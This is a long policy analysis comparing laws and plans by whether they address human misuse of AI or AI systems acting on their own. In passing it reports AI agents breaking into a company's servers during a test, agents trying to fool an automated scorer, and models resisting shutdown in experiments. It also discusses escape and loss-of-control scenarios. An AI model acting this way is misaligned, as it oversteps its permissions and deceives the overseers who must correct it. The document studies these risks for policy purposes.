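A reader can identify the threat model from the first and third questions and use the others to decide whether to believe it. The reader can also compare each measure with the actor the plan names, because a plan may mention only terrorists in its introduction and still contain a measure that makes more sense if the AI might act on its own.

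### Three views of what AI is

FAS traces many policy disagreements to three views of the technology. Each has its own answer to the question about actors.

| View | Main actors | Historical comparison | Typical worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirage | Companies, investors and officials | Cryptocurrency, earlier AI booms | Fraud, wasted money and systems that don't work |
| Normal technology | People and organisations using AI | Steam power, electricity | Misplaced trust, and new abilities for weak attackers |
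| Autonomous power | AI systems, alongside their developers and states | Evolution, pandemics | Concentrated power and loss of control |

On the mirage view, a salesman's exaggerated claims might lead a welfare office to buy software that wrongly cuts off people's benefits. On the normal-technology view, the software might work well in a trial but fail on unusual claims, while tired staff approve whatever it recommends. On the autonomous-power view, officials should also ask what a much more capable successor would do if it could change the records by itself.

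Each view can include more than one threat model. People who expect AI systems to gain power on their own usually worry about misuse too, and someone who considers AI a normal technology can still worry about a limited system that evades its overseers. They disagree more about which danger comes first and whether to wait for direct evidence before acting. Those who fear the most extreme outcomes often rely on trends and thought experiments, because it may be too late to act by the time direct evidence appears.

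People who hold any of the three views support better testing, more openness from developers and more technical staff in government. Sceptics want tests to expose false advertising, while people worried about loss of control want tests to detect models that behave differently when observed.

FAS mainly takes the second and third views. It received funding from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of superintelligence, though FAS says the opinions are the authors' own. FAS also drew on workshops with more than 300 people.

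### FAS on AI as a threat actor

Most of the FAS chapter on threats is about people, including armed forces, criminals, terrorists, and hybrids such as contractors who work for a state that wants to deny involvement. A short passage then discusses whether an AI system could itself be the threat.

The passage relies on instrumental convergence, as Carlsmith's argument does. FAS cites controlled experiments in which models given broad goals tampered with test conditions or resisted shutdown. It also reports critics' objection that many of these experiments used artificial settings and explicitly told the model what goal to pursue. Such experiments show that models can behave this way, but not whether they tend to.

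FAS published this in May 2026. The criticism only partly applies to the attack on Hugging Face two months later. Nobody had told the agents to attack a real company, but they were taking a test, and some of their tasks were impossible.

In its chapter on consequences, FAS describes two routes to a loss of control. On the fast route, AI systems take over AI research, each generation helps build the next, and people can no longer supervise the result. On the slow route, known as gradual disempowerment, governments and companies hand over decisions one at a time to AI until people have little influence left. Shutting down one rogue system would not help on the slow route, because no single system is responsible.

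FAS illustrates the scale of a fast loss of control with the NotPetya computer worm, which did an estimated $10 billion of damage, and the COVID-19 pandemic, which cost the world economy more than $10 trillion. Both the worm and the virus copied themselves beyond anyone's control. Neither could plan, so FAS thinks a rogue AI might do far more harm. That they spread without a strategy also suggests that a fairly simple AI system could be dangerous if it could copy itself. NotPetya fits neither threat model well, since people launched it as a weapon and it then spread far beyond its original target.

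### Five pillars, and a hole that several layers share

FAS recommends five "pillars" of policy, all of which depend on government expertise. To strengthen that expertise, it calls for more independent testing by the Commerce Department, a reserve of AI experts with security clearances whom agencies could call on in a crisis, and channels for sharing warnings with developers and other governments.

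| Pillar | Against people who intend harm | Against AI systems acting on their own |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Measurement and early warning | Test how much a model helps at each stage of an attack | Look for deception, resistance to shutdown and attempts by a model to copy itself out |
| 2. Control of chips, models and access | Protect weights from thieves and restrict dangerous abilities | Keep a model's reasoning readable, and study how it works inside |
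| 3. Rules for using AI in institutions | Limit harmful uses even when the model remains available | Give supervisors the time, information and authority to overrule it |
| 4. An advantage for defenders | Give hospitals and utilities strong tools before attackers get them | Mend flaws that a stray agent could also exploit |
| 5. Resilience | Screen DNA orders and keep backups | Prepare ways to contain a system, shut it down and undo its changes |

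Every pillar addresses both dangers, though the fourth deals mainly with human attackers. In the first pillar, FAS recommends tests based on specific threat models, and its examples are the stages of a cyber attack and the steps towards a biological weapon. Tests for misaligned behaviour come under a separate heading. So even a report that addresses both dangers tends to use "threat model" to mean people misusing AI.

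FAS wants several layers of defence because each has gaps. It borrows the "Swiss cheese" model from research on accidents, in which disaster happens only when the holes in all the slices line up. Suppose a company checks its customers' identities, filters their requests and trains its model to refuse dangerous ones, and that each layer independently stops 80% of malicious users (the numbers are invented). The share that gets through all three is

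0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008

or 0.8%. Now suppose that an honest customer makes a harmless request and the agent breaks into a server to fulfil it. All three layers let the request through, because all three look for a bad customer. A fourth layer of the same kind would reduce the share of malicious users to 0.16% and still do nothing about the agent.

Malicious users' attempts are not independent in practice either, since someone skilled enough to forge an identity may also know how to disguise a request.

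### The senators who named four weapons

In April 2024, Republican Senators Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, Democrat Jack Reed and independent Angus King proposed federal oversight of the most advanced AI models. In a letter to Senate colleagues (Office of Senator Reed, 2024), they warned that terrorists and hostile governments could use AI to develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. The press release from Reed's office, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, also mentions "less sophisticated bad actors."

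The senators relied on warnings from security agencies, congressional testimony and early experiments with chatbots. They conceded that a dedicated person could find much of the information online, but they worried that one tool would gather it all for people with no expertise.

They proposed controls at three points. Companies that sell or rent out large amounts of computing power would report big customers and check who they are. Developers would notify an oversight body before training a frontier model, protect the model against theft and build in safeguards against the four dangers. They would also need a licence before releasing it, which might allow open publication of a low-risk model but limit a riskier one to vetted customers.

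The licensing body could consider only the four named dangers. If a company applied to release an agent that refused every question about weapons but had lied to its testers about its own errors, the body would have no clear ground for refusing the licence, even if the testers found the lying alarming.

Notice before training is the measure hardest to explain by misuse alone, because a terrorist can't use a model that doesn't exist yet. The senators had some reason for it, since thieves might steal a model early and some safeguards, such as removing hazardous training data, have to happen before training. But early notice would be at least as useful against the danger they left out, AI systems acting on their own.

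The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that has long warned about loss of control, pointed out this omission in a reply to the senators (MIRI, 2024). It welcomed the framework and asked for tests, starting during training, of what models might do on their own. It also wanted security standards to stop models from copying their own weights elsewhere and to stop people from stealing them. MIRI expected the same security measures to help with both at first.

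MIRI considers autonomy tests harder than misuse tests because an autonomy tester has to discover everything a model can do. A misuse tester needs to find out what people can get from the model, and experts can point out the most dangerous things to try. MIRI admitted that nobody yet knew how to do either kind of test properly.

Its comment on the framework's size threshold is also revealing. The senators would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the figure in President Biden's executive order on AI. MIRI estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of ability halves about every eight months. After two years there would have been three halvings, so a developer could match a model that had just reached the threshold with

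10²⁶ ÷ 2³ = 1.25 × 10²⁵

operations, and the rules would not apply. That is a serious gap if the danger is a terrorist, who can do harm with an old level of ability. It matters less if the danger is loss of control by the most capable system in the world, because that system would probably still exceed the threshold. The senators' threshold therefore suits the threat they did not mention somewhat better than the one they did.

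### What the bill kept and what it narrowed

In December 2024 the four senators and Democrat Maggie Hassan turned the framework into a bill, the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024). The bill added radiological weapons to the list and proposed an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. Congress did not pass it before the session ended two weeks later.

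Romney's explanation also changed a little. In April he cited risks to national security and to "our humanity at large." In December he spoke of national security, terrorists and adversaries in a statement from Senator Hassan's office, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*. A press quotation is weak evidence, but the bill itself also kept closely to weapons and cyber risks.

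*Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*, MacKenzie's announcement for an advocacy group, described the bill differently, welcoming it as protection against both "misuse and misalignment". The bill's text partly supports this description, because it defines red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults, broadly enough to include "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors". But the behaviour must relate to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks, and the required testing standards could address only those risks. They might cover an agent that hacks by itself, as a cyber risk, but not one that deceives its operators about something unrelated to the listed risks.

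A second limit is that a covered model must, by definition, be "accessible to users in the United States". A company could argue that this excludes a research model it never released. But its own employees might count as users, and the bill treats anyone who begins a training run as a developer. The drafters probably did not have this case in mind, but the bill would have required the office to study unforeseen risks and report to Congress, with the first study due within three years.

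The bill's rules on hardware are less dependent on release. It covers data centres able to perform 10²⁰ operations a second. At that theoretical speed, a centre would reach the model threshold in

10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 1,000,000 seconds

or about 11.6 days, and in practice training would take longer. These centres would have to report their facilities, so the office could have known where large training runs might take place even if the resulting models stayed secret.

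### One plan with two dangers

The consultancy Gladstone AI published its *AI Action Plan* (2024) a few weeks before the senators' letter. It names two dangers: weaponisation, in which people turn AI into a weapon, and loss of control, in which AI systems escape the developers building them.

In the proposed sequence, as summarised by Claims Journal (2024), the United States would begin with temporary safeguards, including export controls on the supply chain for advanced AI. It would use the time gained to build basic oversight, then create a regulatory agency with legal powers, and finally extend the system to other countries.

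Export controls fit misuse more obviously than loss of control, since an American company can lose control of its model whether or not anyone ships chips abroad. Gladstone argues that the spread of AI capabilities makes both dangers worse, because more developers means more possible attackers and more places where a model could escape. This is plausible, but it supports export controls as a protection against loss of control only if the developers who still have chips are careful. The later steps matter so much under this threat model because they regulate American developers too.

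The senators and Gladstone both propose that government supervise AI developers, but they differ over what supervisors should look for. Under Gladstone's plan, a developer that does not understand its own model is part of the danger, even if it protects the model perfectly from theft.

### A race plan that pays for control research

America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, is mainly concerned that the United States might lose its lead in AI to a rival, above all China (the dominance model). Misuse is a secondary concern. The plan calls for fewer regulatory obstacles, more data centres and power stations, wider exports of American AI to allies, and tighter controls on chips for adversaries. It also calls for federal evaluators to examine whether frontier models could help with cyber attacks and weapons, and for stricter screening of customers who order synthetic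 DNA.

Two measures fit less well. The plan encourages companies to publish open-weight models, which could spread American technology and keep users from Chinese alternatives, but terrorists can download the same files. The plan also supports research on how models reach their decisions (interpretability) and how people can keep them within limits (control). The military's need for dependable, predictable weapons explains this support at least partly, while a rival's lead does not. So an official could support the research without believing that an AI system might try to escape.

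FAS notes that its own proposal for a stronger federal testing centre agrees with the plan, though the reasons behind the two differ. The agreement may not last once the centre has to decide what to test first.

### A report that leaves the measures to governments

The International AI Safety Report 2026 treats malicious use by people and malfunctions, which include loss of control, as separate risks. It also discusses wider effects, such as those on jobs. It defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. This definition depends on what people can still do, regardless of the system's motives.

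The report surveys evidence and methods of managing risk but does not recommend policies. It discusses testing, layers of safeguards and preparation for failures, which all make sense under either threat model. Its wide support depends partly on the lack of recommendations, because governments that disagree about regulation can accept the same summary of evidence.

| Document | Actor | Harm feared | Main measures | Measure that its threat model explains least well |
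|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senators' framework, 2024 | Terrorists, hostile states and other bad actors | Biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear weapons | Customer checks, safeguards and licences | Notice before training |
| Gladstone plan, 2024 | People with AI weapons, and AI systems themselves | Weaponisation and loss of control | Export controls, oversight and a new agency | None, if wider spread raises both risks |
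| White House plan, 2025 | Rival states, then malicious users | A lost lead, attacks and weapons | Faster building, exports to allies and chip controls | Support for open weights, and for research on control |
| International report, 2026 | Both people and AI systems | Malicious use, malfunctions and wider social effects | Describes methods without choosing a policy | Does not apply |

Research on control and notice before training, both in the last column, may be among the better ideas in their documents, so the column is not a list of mistakes. A document can include a useful measure that its threat model does little to support, but such a measure is easy to drop when somebody wants a shorter bill.

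### An unreleased model breaks into a company

A harder test for a law is an event that its drafters may not have expected. Suppose an AI company is testing an unreleased model, and the model breaks into another company's servers, as OpenAI's agents did in July, though nobody told it to. Whether a law covers this depends on whether it recognises this kind of danger, whether it applies before release, and how much harm it requires.

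President Biden's Executive Order 14110 (2023, since revoked) defined a "dual-use foundation model" largely by its dangerous abilities. It gave three kinds of example: making it much easier for non-experts to produce CBRN weapons, enabling powerful automated cyber attacks, and evading human control through deception, the last of which involves no human attacker.

The order required developers of the largest models to report to the Commerce Department whether or not they released the models. It therefore probably would have covered the model in the test case, though it only required information and did not forbid the break-in. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The four senators' letter, written before then, described the order's concern with catastrophe as a focus on CBRN and cyber risks and left out the clause on evading control.

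**The European code.** The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI names four systemic risks, which Chin lists as cyber offence, CBRN, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Cyber offence and CBRN suggest human attackers. Loss of control does not require an attacker, and manipulation could come from a person using a model or from the model itself.

The code thus includes the danger in the test case. But the code helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, which mainly regulates models that companies put on the European market and largely exempts earlier research and testing. The company would have to take the danger into account if it later sold the model in Europe, but the Act might not apply if it kept the model as a research tool.

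**California's SB 53.** This 2025 law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that does at least one of these things:

- gives expert-level help with a CBRN weapon;
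- carries out a cyber attack, or something that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The first part of SB 53's definition concerns people trying to build a weapon, and the other two describe an AI system acting alone. The definition also covers a developer's own use of a model, and large developers must send the state a summary of the risks they find in that use. Of the texts compared here, SB 53 fits the test case best.

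But July's attack injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion of damage. SB 53 also requires developers to report some smaller incidents, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, if the deception shows that catastrophe has become materially more likely. The law exempts deception in tests designed to bring it out. OpenAI's agents tried to fool an automated scorer, but they did so during a test of hacking skill rather than honesty. Lawyers could dispute whether fooling that scorer counts as getting around the developer's controls.

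**New York's RAISE Act.** The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 set the threshold for harm at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It covered harm from CBRN weapons and from models that act without meaningful human intervention in ways that would be crimes if a person did them. Because many crimes require intent, a court would have to use an odd legal fiction and ask what a person who did the same thing would have intended.

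Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. It takes effect in January 2027, so it did not apply to the July attack. For a similar attack after that date, the answer should be much the same as in California. The Act would cover that kind of danger, and the argument would be about the amount of harm.

| Text | Recognises an AI acting alone | Applies before release | Would it cover the test case? |
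|---|---|---|---|
| Order 14110 (revoked) | Yes, through evasion of control | Yes | Probably, as a duty to report on the model |
| 2024 Senate bill (not passed) | Only if it counts as a cyber risk | Unclear | Doubtful |
| EU code | Yes, through loss of control | Only partly | Doubtful if the company never sells the model |
| SB 53 | Yes, in two of three categories | Yes | Yes in kind, but the harm may be too small |
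| RAISE Act | Yes | Largely as in California | Yes in kind from 2027, with the same doubt about harm |

Thresholds of harm seem to fit the threat of people misusing AI better than the threat of AI systems acting on their own. A group that wants to kill thousands will probably do little damage before it succeeds, so there are few smaller incidents to report. AI agents that overstep their tasks may cause many small incidents that warn of a larger one. A law that applies only after 50 casualties would miss most of these, and regulators would learn about them only if a separate reporting rule covered near misses.

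FAS recommends treating SB 53 and the RAISE Act as ways to gather evidence rather than simply making either one federal law. It also wants a national system for reporting AI incidents, including near misses. Such a system would help with the July attack, where the most useful information was how it happened.

### New names for the institutes

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the change reflected a focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks and crime. In FAS's terms, the institute's language moved from accidents to adversaries, which might have suggested that it would lose interest in AI systems acting on their own.

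The institute, AISI, has both investigated the AI-actor threat model and published criticism of it, though its name suggests neither. It counted the 19 unsanctioned actions by agents in its test runs and measured how often GPT-6 Astra launched a simulated attack that nobody had requested. FAS also cites a July 2025 publication in which the institute compared research on "scheming" AI with the old search for language in apes and called for better evidence before anyone says that a model is plotting.

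In June 2025, the United States renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Department asked it to focus on demonstrable risks, such as cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to look for hidden weaknesses in foreign AI systems. These are mostly threats from people and rival states. The word "demonstrable" also matters, because in 2025 it was easier to demonstrate that a chatbot answered a dangerous question than that an agent might escape. After July 2026, the focus on demonstrable risks supports testing for both dangerous answers and escape.

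FAS wants CAISI to have more staff and money, and a remit that covers how models behave as well as what they can do. In February 2026, a bipartisan group of senators reintroduced a bill that would establish the centre in law. The last commerce secretary changed the centre's name, and without a law a future one could change its priorities just as easily.

### The accord and the task force

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement. According to the Associated Press, the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work.

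These measures make most sense if the danger may begin inside the company, because an auditor checks the developer itself. The accord therefore suits the AI-actor threat model, and also the fear that a company's leaders might misuse their own models. An auditor would have to examine training runs as well as finished products to be much use against either threat.

Jay Clayton's White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, aims instead to keep the United States ahead, a goal that comes from the dominance model. An auditor who found a serious fault in a training run would want the company to stop and repair it, but an official whose job is to stay ahead of China would have a reason to object. The accord gives the auditor no legal power to make the company stop.

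## Whether policy should start from human misuse

A legislature with time for one AI bill, or a testing centre with twenty staff, has to choose which danger to address first. A common proposal is to start with misuse, which most people already recognise as a danger, and turn to AI systems acting on their own once there is better evidence about that threat.

### The case for beginning with people

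One argument for starting from human misuse is that malicious people are already known to exist. Aum Shinrikyo released sarin decades before chatbots, and the GTG-1002 hackers used Claude to spy. The two writers in Breakthrough Journal complain that worry about misaligned models has diverted time and attention from these far more obvious risks, and say that in their experience new risks usually closely resemble old ones.

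Terrorists are real, and until July 2026 AI systems acting on their own were a mostly hypothetical threat. That contrast is weaker now that AI agents have broken into a company without being told to. Neither threat has yet produced a catastrophe, and the laboratory trial with novices found no clear gain from chatbots, so both camps are extrapolating from smaller events.

Misuse also has institutions ready to deal with it. The Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors, police forces have cybercrime units, and customs officers already look for smuggled weapon parts. A government can add AI to their duties far sooner than it can build an agency for runaway software. (The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, so the head start is smaller for biological weapons.)

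But these institutions look for human enemies. An arms inspector has no reason to visit a training run, and a detective starts by looking for someone with a motive. In September 2026, two months after the attack on Hugging Face, the White House's national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, spoke of keeping AI away from "people who would do us harm, our adversaries". The journalists Sanger and Volz note that he did not directly address the agents that had escaped. One speech is weak evidence about a whole office, but an official who watches only for adversaries could do that job perfectly and still miss a danger that starts in an American company's laboratory.

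Another advantage of starting with misuse is that researchers can test for it. They can give some people a chatbot and others a search engine, and count how many in each group finish the task. Easier tests can mislead, though. The Federation of American Scientists points out that a high score on virology questions does not show that a model can help anyone do harmful laboratory work, just as a good score on the American law-school entrance test does not show that it can practise law. Researchers can also measure harmful actions that nobody asked a model to take. Britain's AISI, for example, counted GPT-6 Astra's unrequested attacks in a simulation. But it is hard to know whether a model that behaves well in a test will behave well elsewhere. This favours starting with misuse, although by less than people often assume.

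Politicians can also agree more easily on measures against misuse. A senator who thinks runaway AI is science fiction can vote for screening DNA orders alongside one who fears it. But even people who agree that misuse is dangerous may disagree about what to do. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, accepts most of the argument that widely available AI could help someone kill thousands or millions of people. She rejects its last step, that only a strict regime to stop such models from spreading can manage the risk, because she thinks such a regime would be ineffective and would damage freedom. Politicians can also preserve an agreement by leaving out whatever they dispute, as the four senators did with AI acting on its own. They may then feel that they have dealt with the subject.

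The last argument is that measures against misuse also help against AI acting alone. Security that keeps thieves from a model's weights also makes it harder for the model to copy itself out, and Ngo expects much of the technical work to overlap. But how much the measures help depends on which ones officials choose, and officials choose with a particular danger in mind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that checking customers' identities cuts the expected harm from misuse by 5 and the harm from AI acting alone by nothing, while monitoring everything a model does, inside the company and outside, cuts each by 4. An official who counts only misuse will choose identity checks (5 against 4), while one who counts both dangers will choose monitoring (8 against 5). Starting from misuse can therefore lead officials to pass over measures that would have helped with both.

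Many measures against misuse also rely on the developer, so they could work perfectly while the developer's own model attacked somebody else's servers.

Misuse is therefore a sensible starting point for rules about chemicals, laboratories and DNA orders, which apply to whoever places the order, but a poor one for rules about what AI companies do on their own premises. The rules for companies can't wait until the others are finished, because the companies are already training the models.

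### If the evidence comes too late

Putting AI actors second assumes that evidence about them will arrive in time to act on it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) describes an evidence dilemma that casts doubt on this assumption, because a government that waits for proof may get it too late.

The dilemma applies to misuse as well, but it is worse for harm that nobody can undo. A simple model shows why. Let acting now cost 1 unit, whether or not the danger turns out to be real. Let *p* be the chance that it is real, *q* the chance that convincing evidence arrives in time, and *H* the harm if it doesn't. Assume too that timely action always works. A government that waits then has an expected cost of

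p × [q × 1 + (1 − q) × H]

and waiting is better only if this is less than 1.

| Chance that the danger is real | Harm if the evidence is late | Waiting is better if the chance of timely evidence is above |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 53% |
| 10% | 100 | 91% |
| 1% | 100 | 0% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 99% |

If a danger has a 10% probability and would do limited harm, a government can reasonably wait if the chance of a warning is at least 53%. If the harm is five times as great, the required chance rises to 91%, as the second row shows. Raising the cost of acting by the same factor, from 1 to 5, brings it back down to 53%.

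The chance of a timely warning depends on the threat. A cult building a weapon may give no sign until it succeeds. AI agents that overstep their tasks have already caused a series of small incidents, which is a reason to expect warnings, at least while agents are bad at hiding what they do. Ben Buchanan of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by Sanger and Volz, thinks AI is progressing so fast that governments can respond only "too early or too late", and that the world has already missed its chance to be early.

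### Starting from the AI instead

The main reason to put AI actors first is how bad the worst outcome could be. Survivors of almost any terrorist attack can mourn, rebuild and change the law, but nobody would be able to change anything after a permanent loss of control. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the risk of mass extinction over the next decade was above 10%. Sanger and Volz contrast this estimate with the "1 percent doctrine" of Dick Cheney, the American vice president at the time of the September 11 attacks. Cheney feared that Pakistani scientists might help Al Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, and held that the government had to act even if the chance was remote.

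A second reason is that a policy designed for AI systems acting on their own would set up monitoring inside the developer. Monitoring meant to detect a model escaping might also detect a thief copying the weights or an executive training a model to be secretly loyal to him, so the policy could also protect against human misuse.

The obvious weakness of Cheney's doctrine is that if the imagined harm is large enough, even a 1% chance justifies acting unless a warning is almost certain, as the last row of the table shows. Anybody can then win the argument by imagining something worse. So the chance itself needs defending, and it rests on premises that critics call speculative. The Breakthrough Journal article discusses a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, which tried to rule out ways that AI might cause human extinction. RAND ruled out nuclear war because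 there are too few warheads to kill everyone, but found it plausible that an AI could cause extinction by secretly producing very powerful greenhouse gases. The article objects that an AI able to secretly take over factories to make gas could also make more warheads.

This is a good question, but it casts doubt on RAND's reassurance about nuclear war at least as much as on the gas scenario. The writers make a stronger point when they say that extinction is the wrong standard, since a nuclear war that killed hundreds of millions would also be unthinkable. Misuse could also do permanent damage, for instance if a dictator used loyal AI systems to make himself impossible to overthrow. The argument from the worst outcome therefore supports starting from AI actors less clearly than it first seems to.

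Another objection is that nobody knows what result would show that a model is safe to leave unwatched, especially if it behaves differently when it recognises a test. Without such a result to aim for, a government might keep its restrictions for ever, or drop them as soon as industry objected.

Restrictions also have drawbacks. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a 2026 follow-up to Narayanan and Kapoor's work on AI as a normal technology, defines an intervention as "extraordinary" if it acts on harm that people expect but have not seen, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. The more of these features an intervention has, the stronger its justification has to be. Licences for new models and bans on open weights do badly by this standard because they burden toolmakers and honest users to stop a few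 criminals.

The essay is about misuse, however, and its second feature hardly applies to AI actors. A developer whose agents break into another company is directly responsible, so a rule requiring it to monitor them burdens the right party. Some of the expected harm has also occurred since July, though it has been small so far. The essay's objection remains strong against a halt to all frontier training, which would be based on harm that nobody has yet seen, but it is weak against compulsory monitoring and outside inspection of training runs.

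### Defending the target, whoever attacks

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather defend against particular dangers one by one than begin with the attacker. Their original 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, proposes resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks. They warn that drastic measures against uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

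Defending the target is appealing because the same defense can work against both threats. In the invented hospital, one new password would have kept out both intruders. Vaccine stocks and good disease monitoring help whether a cult released the pathogen or an AI system hired people to make it. A nuclear launch procedure that requires two officers to turn keys by hand protects against both hackers and faulty software. These defenses can be funded before anyone settles whether an AI system can have intentions.

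The 2026 follow-up also argues from the history of nuclear weapons. Treaties slowed their spread at enormous cost, and worked as well as they did because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. The follow-up argues that AI has no such bottleneck, and puts the gap between the best models and publicly available ones at a few months at most. It concludes that defenders should prepare for attackers to have the same abilities. It still accepts milder steps, such as voluntary tests before release, if they give defenders more time.

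Those months can be valuable. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, says in ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber* that AI automates both attack and defence, and that whoever moves first gains an advantage that is large "but perishable". For example, software makers might get a flaw-finding model six months before criminals do, and take two months to find and fix the flaws in their software. A hospital that installs the fixes within three months would have them at least a month before criminals get the model. A hospital that updates its systems once a year may gain nothing from the head start.

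Delay and defence therefore work best together. The Federation of American Scientists recommends both, and warns against using resilience as an excuse to tolerate risks that are preventable at the source.

The approach becomes harder when the target contains AI. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that American critical infrastructure is coming to depend on AI faster than anyone can safeguard it. A water company that lets an agent run its pumps has given it access that an outside attacker would have to break in to get. The company then has to guard against its own agent as well as outsiders.

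A greater difficulty arises when an attacker can try many targets. Suppose each target withstands 99% of attacks, independently of the others. A human gang with time for five attempts has about a 5% chance of breaching at least one target, while a swarm of AI agents that tries a thousand is almost certain to do so.

One successful break-in is rarely a disaster, so defenders can concentrate on the few targets whose loss would be disastrous. If there are ten of these and each withstands 99.99% of attacks, the chance that at least one falls when the swarm tries them all is about 0.1%. This works only if defenders have chosen the right ten. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within 2 to 10 years AI will begin to improve itself in a loop, and will eventually be able to do things that Narayanan and Kapoor treat as impossible in their calculations. Such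 a system might attack through something that nobody had thought to defend.

If that forecast is right, defending targets would fail, but most other safeguards would be likely to fail too, because people would have designed them for weaker systems. The forecast is a better argument for slowing down than for leaving the hospitals undefended. Defending targets makes sense against agents like those of 2026, which used weaknesses that people could find and repair.

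Defending targets offers little against gradual disempowerment, which involves no attack. The targets also have to include AI companies' own training systems, because an agent that secretly controlled a developer's training systems could influence every later model. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's call for more spending on control.

### How 272 experts ranked the dangers

One way to choose between these positions is to ask people who study the risks. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) put the question to 272 experts from 37 countries in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

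The experts considered 24 kinds of risk. For each one they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that it might cause by 2030. They did this twice, once assuming that nobody took extra measures and once assuming that governments and companies made practical, affordable efforts. The top level, "catastrophic", meant something like more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

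| Risk | Who or what causes the harm | Chance of catastrophe without extra measures | With practical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | People, AI systems or accidents | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | People using AI | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | Companies, governments and other powerful groups | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misalignment | AI systems | About 17% | 9% |
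| Competitive races | Companies and states | 16.6% | 7% |

Misuse comes out slightly ahead of misalignment, but the 95% interval for weapons and cyberattacks runs from 15.1% to 27.5%, which easily includes the figure for misalignment. The top category doesn't help to separate the two threat models, because it covers abilities such as hacking and deception whether a criminal or a misaligned model uses them. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that this category overlaps with weapons and cyberattacks.

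In a separate question, all the experts could pick up to three risks that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 26.8% chose them. Concentration of power followed with 23.5%.

The experts agreed more about responsibility. For nearly every risk, they assigned high responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They thought users and the public were the most vulnerable but much less responsible for prevention. These answers support rules for developers under either threat model. However, competition gives developers a reason to cut corners and to press governments for weaker rules, so both responsible groups could fail together.

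The percentages call for caution. The panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, who may worry more than most, and specialists tend to give higher chances of extreme outcomes than people with a record of accurate forecasting. Earlier forecasting tournaments produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, though for a much worse catastrophe, with deaths in the hundreds of millions. The experts also disagreed sharply about risks with no historical record, including misalignment. Some considered it implausible in current systems, while others thought it unlikely but quickly catastrophic if it happened. The average of 17% may therefore be close to what only a few of them believe.

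The scale also doesn't account for whether people could recover from a catastrophe, which is central to the main argument for putting AI actors first. It counts both a computer worm that costs $100 billion and an event that kills everyone as catastrophic, so the two risks could get the same score. The five-year limit excludes anything experts expect after 2030, and the study ended months before the attack on Hugging Face, which might have changed some answers.

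The experts rated the size of each danger but not which measures would reduce it, and that omission matters most to a government with a budget. Suppose a billion dollars could cut either the chance of a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks from 21% to 20%, or the chance of one from misalignment from 17% to 12%. (These reductions are invented.) The money would do more good against misalignment, even though the experts ranked it lower. The study's figures for "practical measures" can't replace the invented reductions, because each expert could imagine a different set of measures, and larger risks have more room to fall. Saeri and colleagues suggest asking experts next how well particular measures would work and how practical they are.
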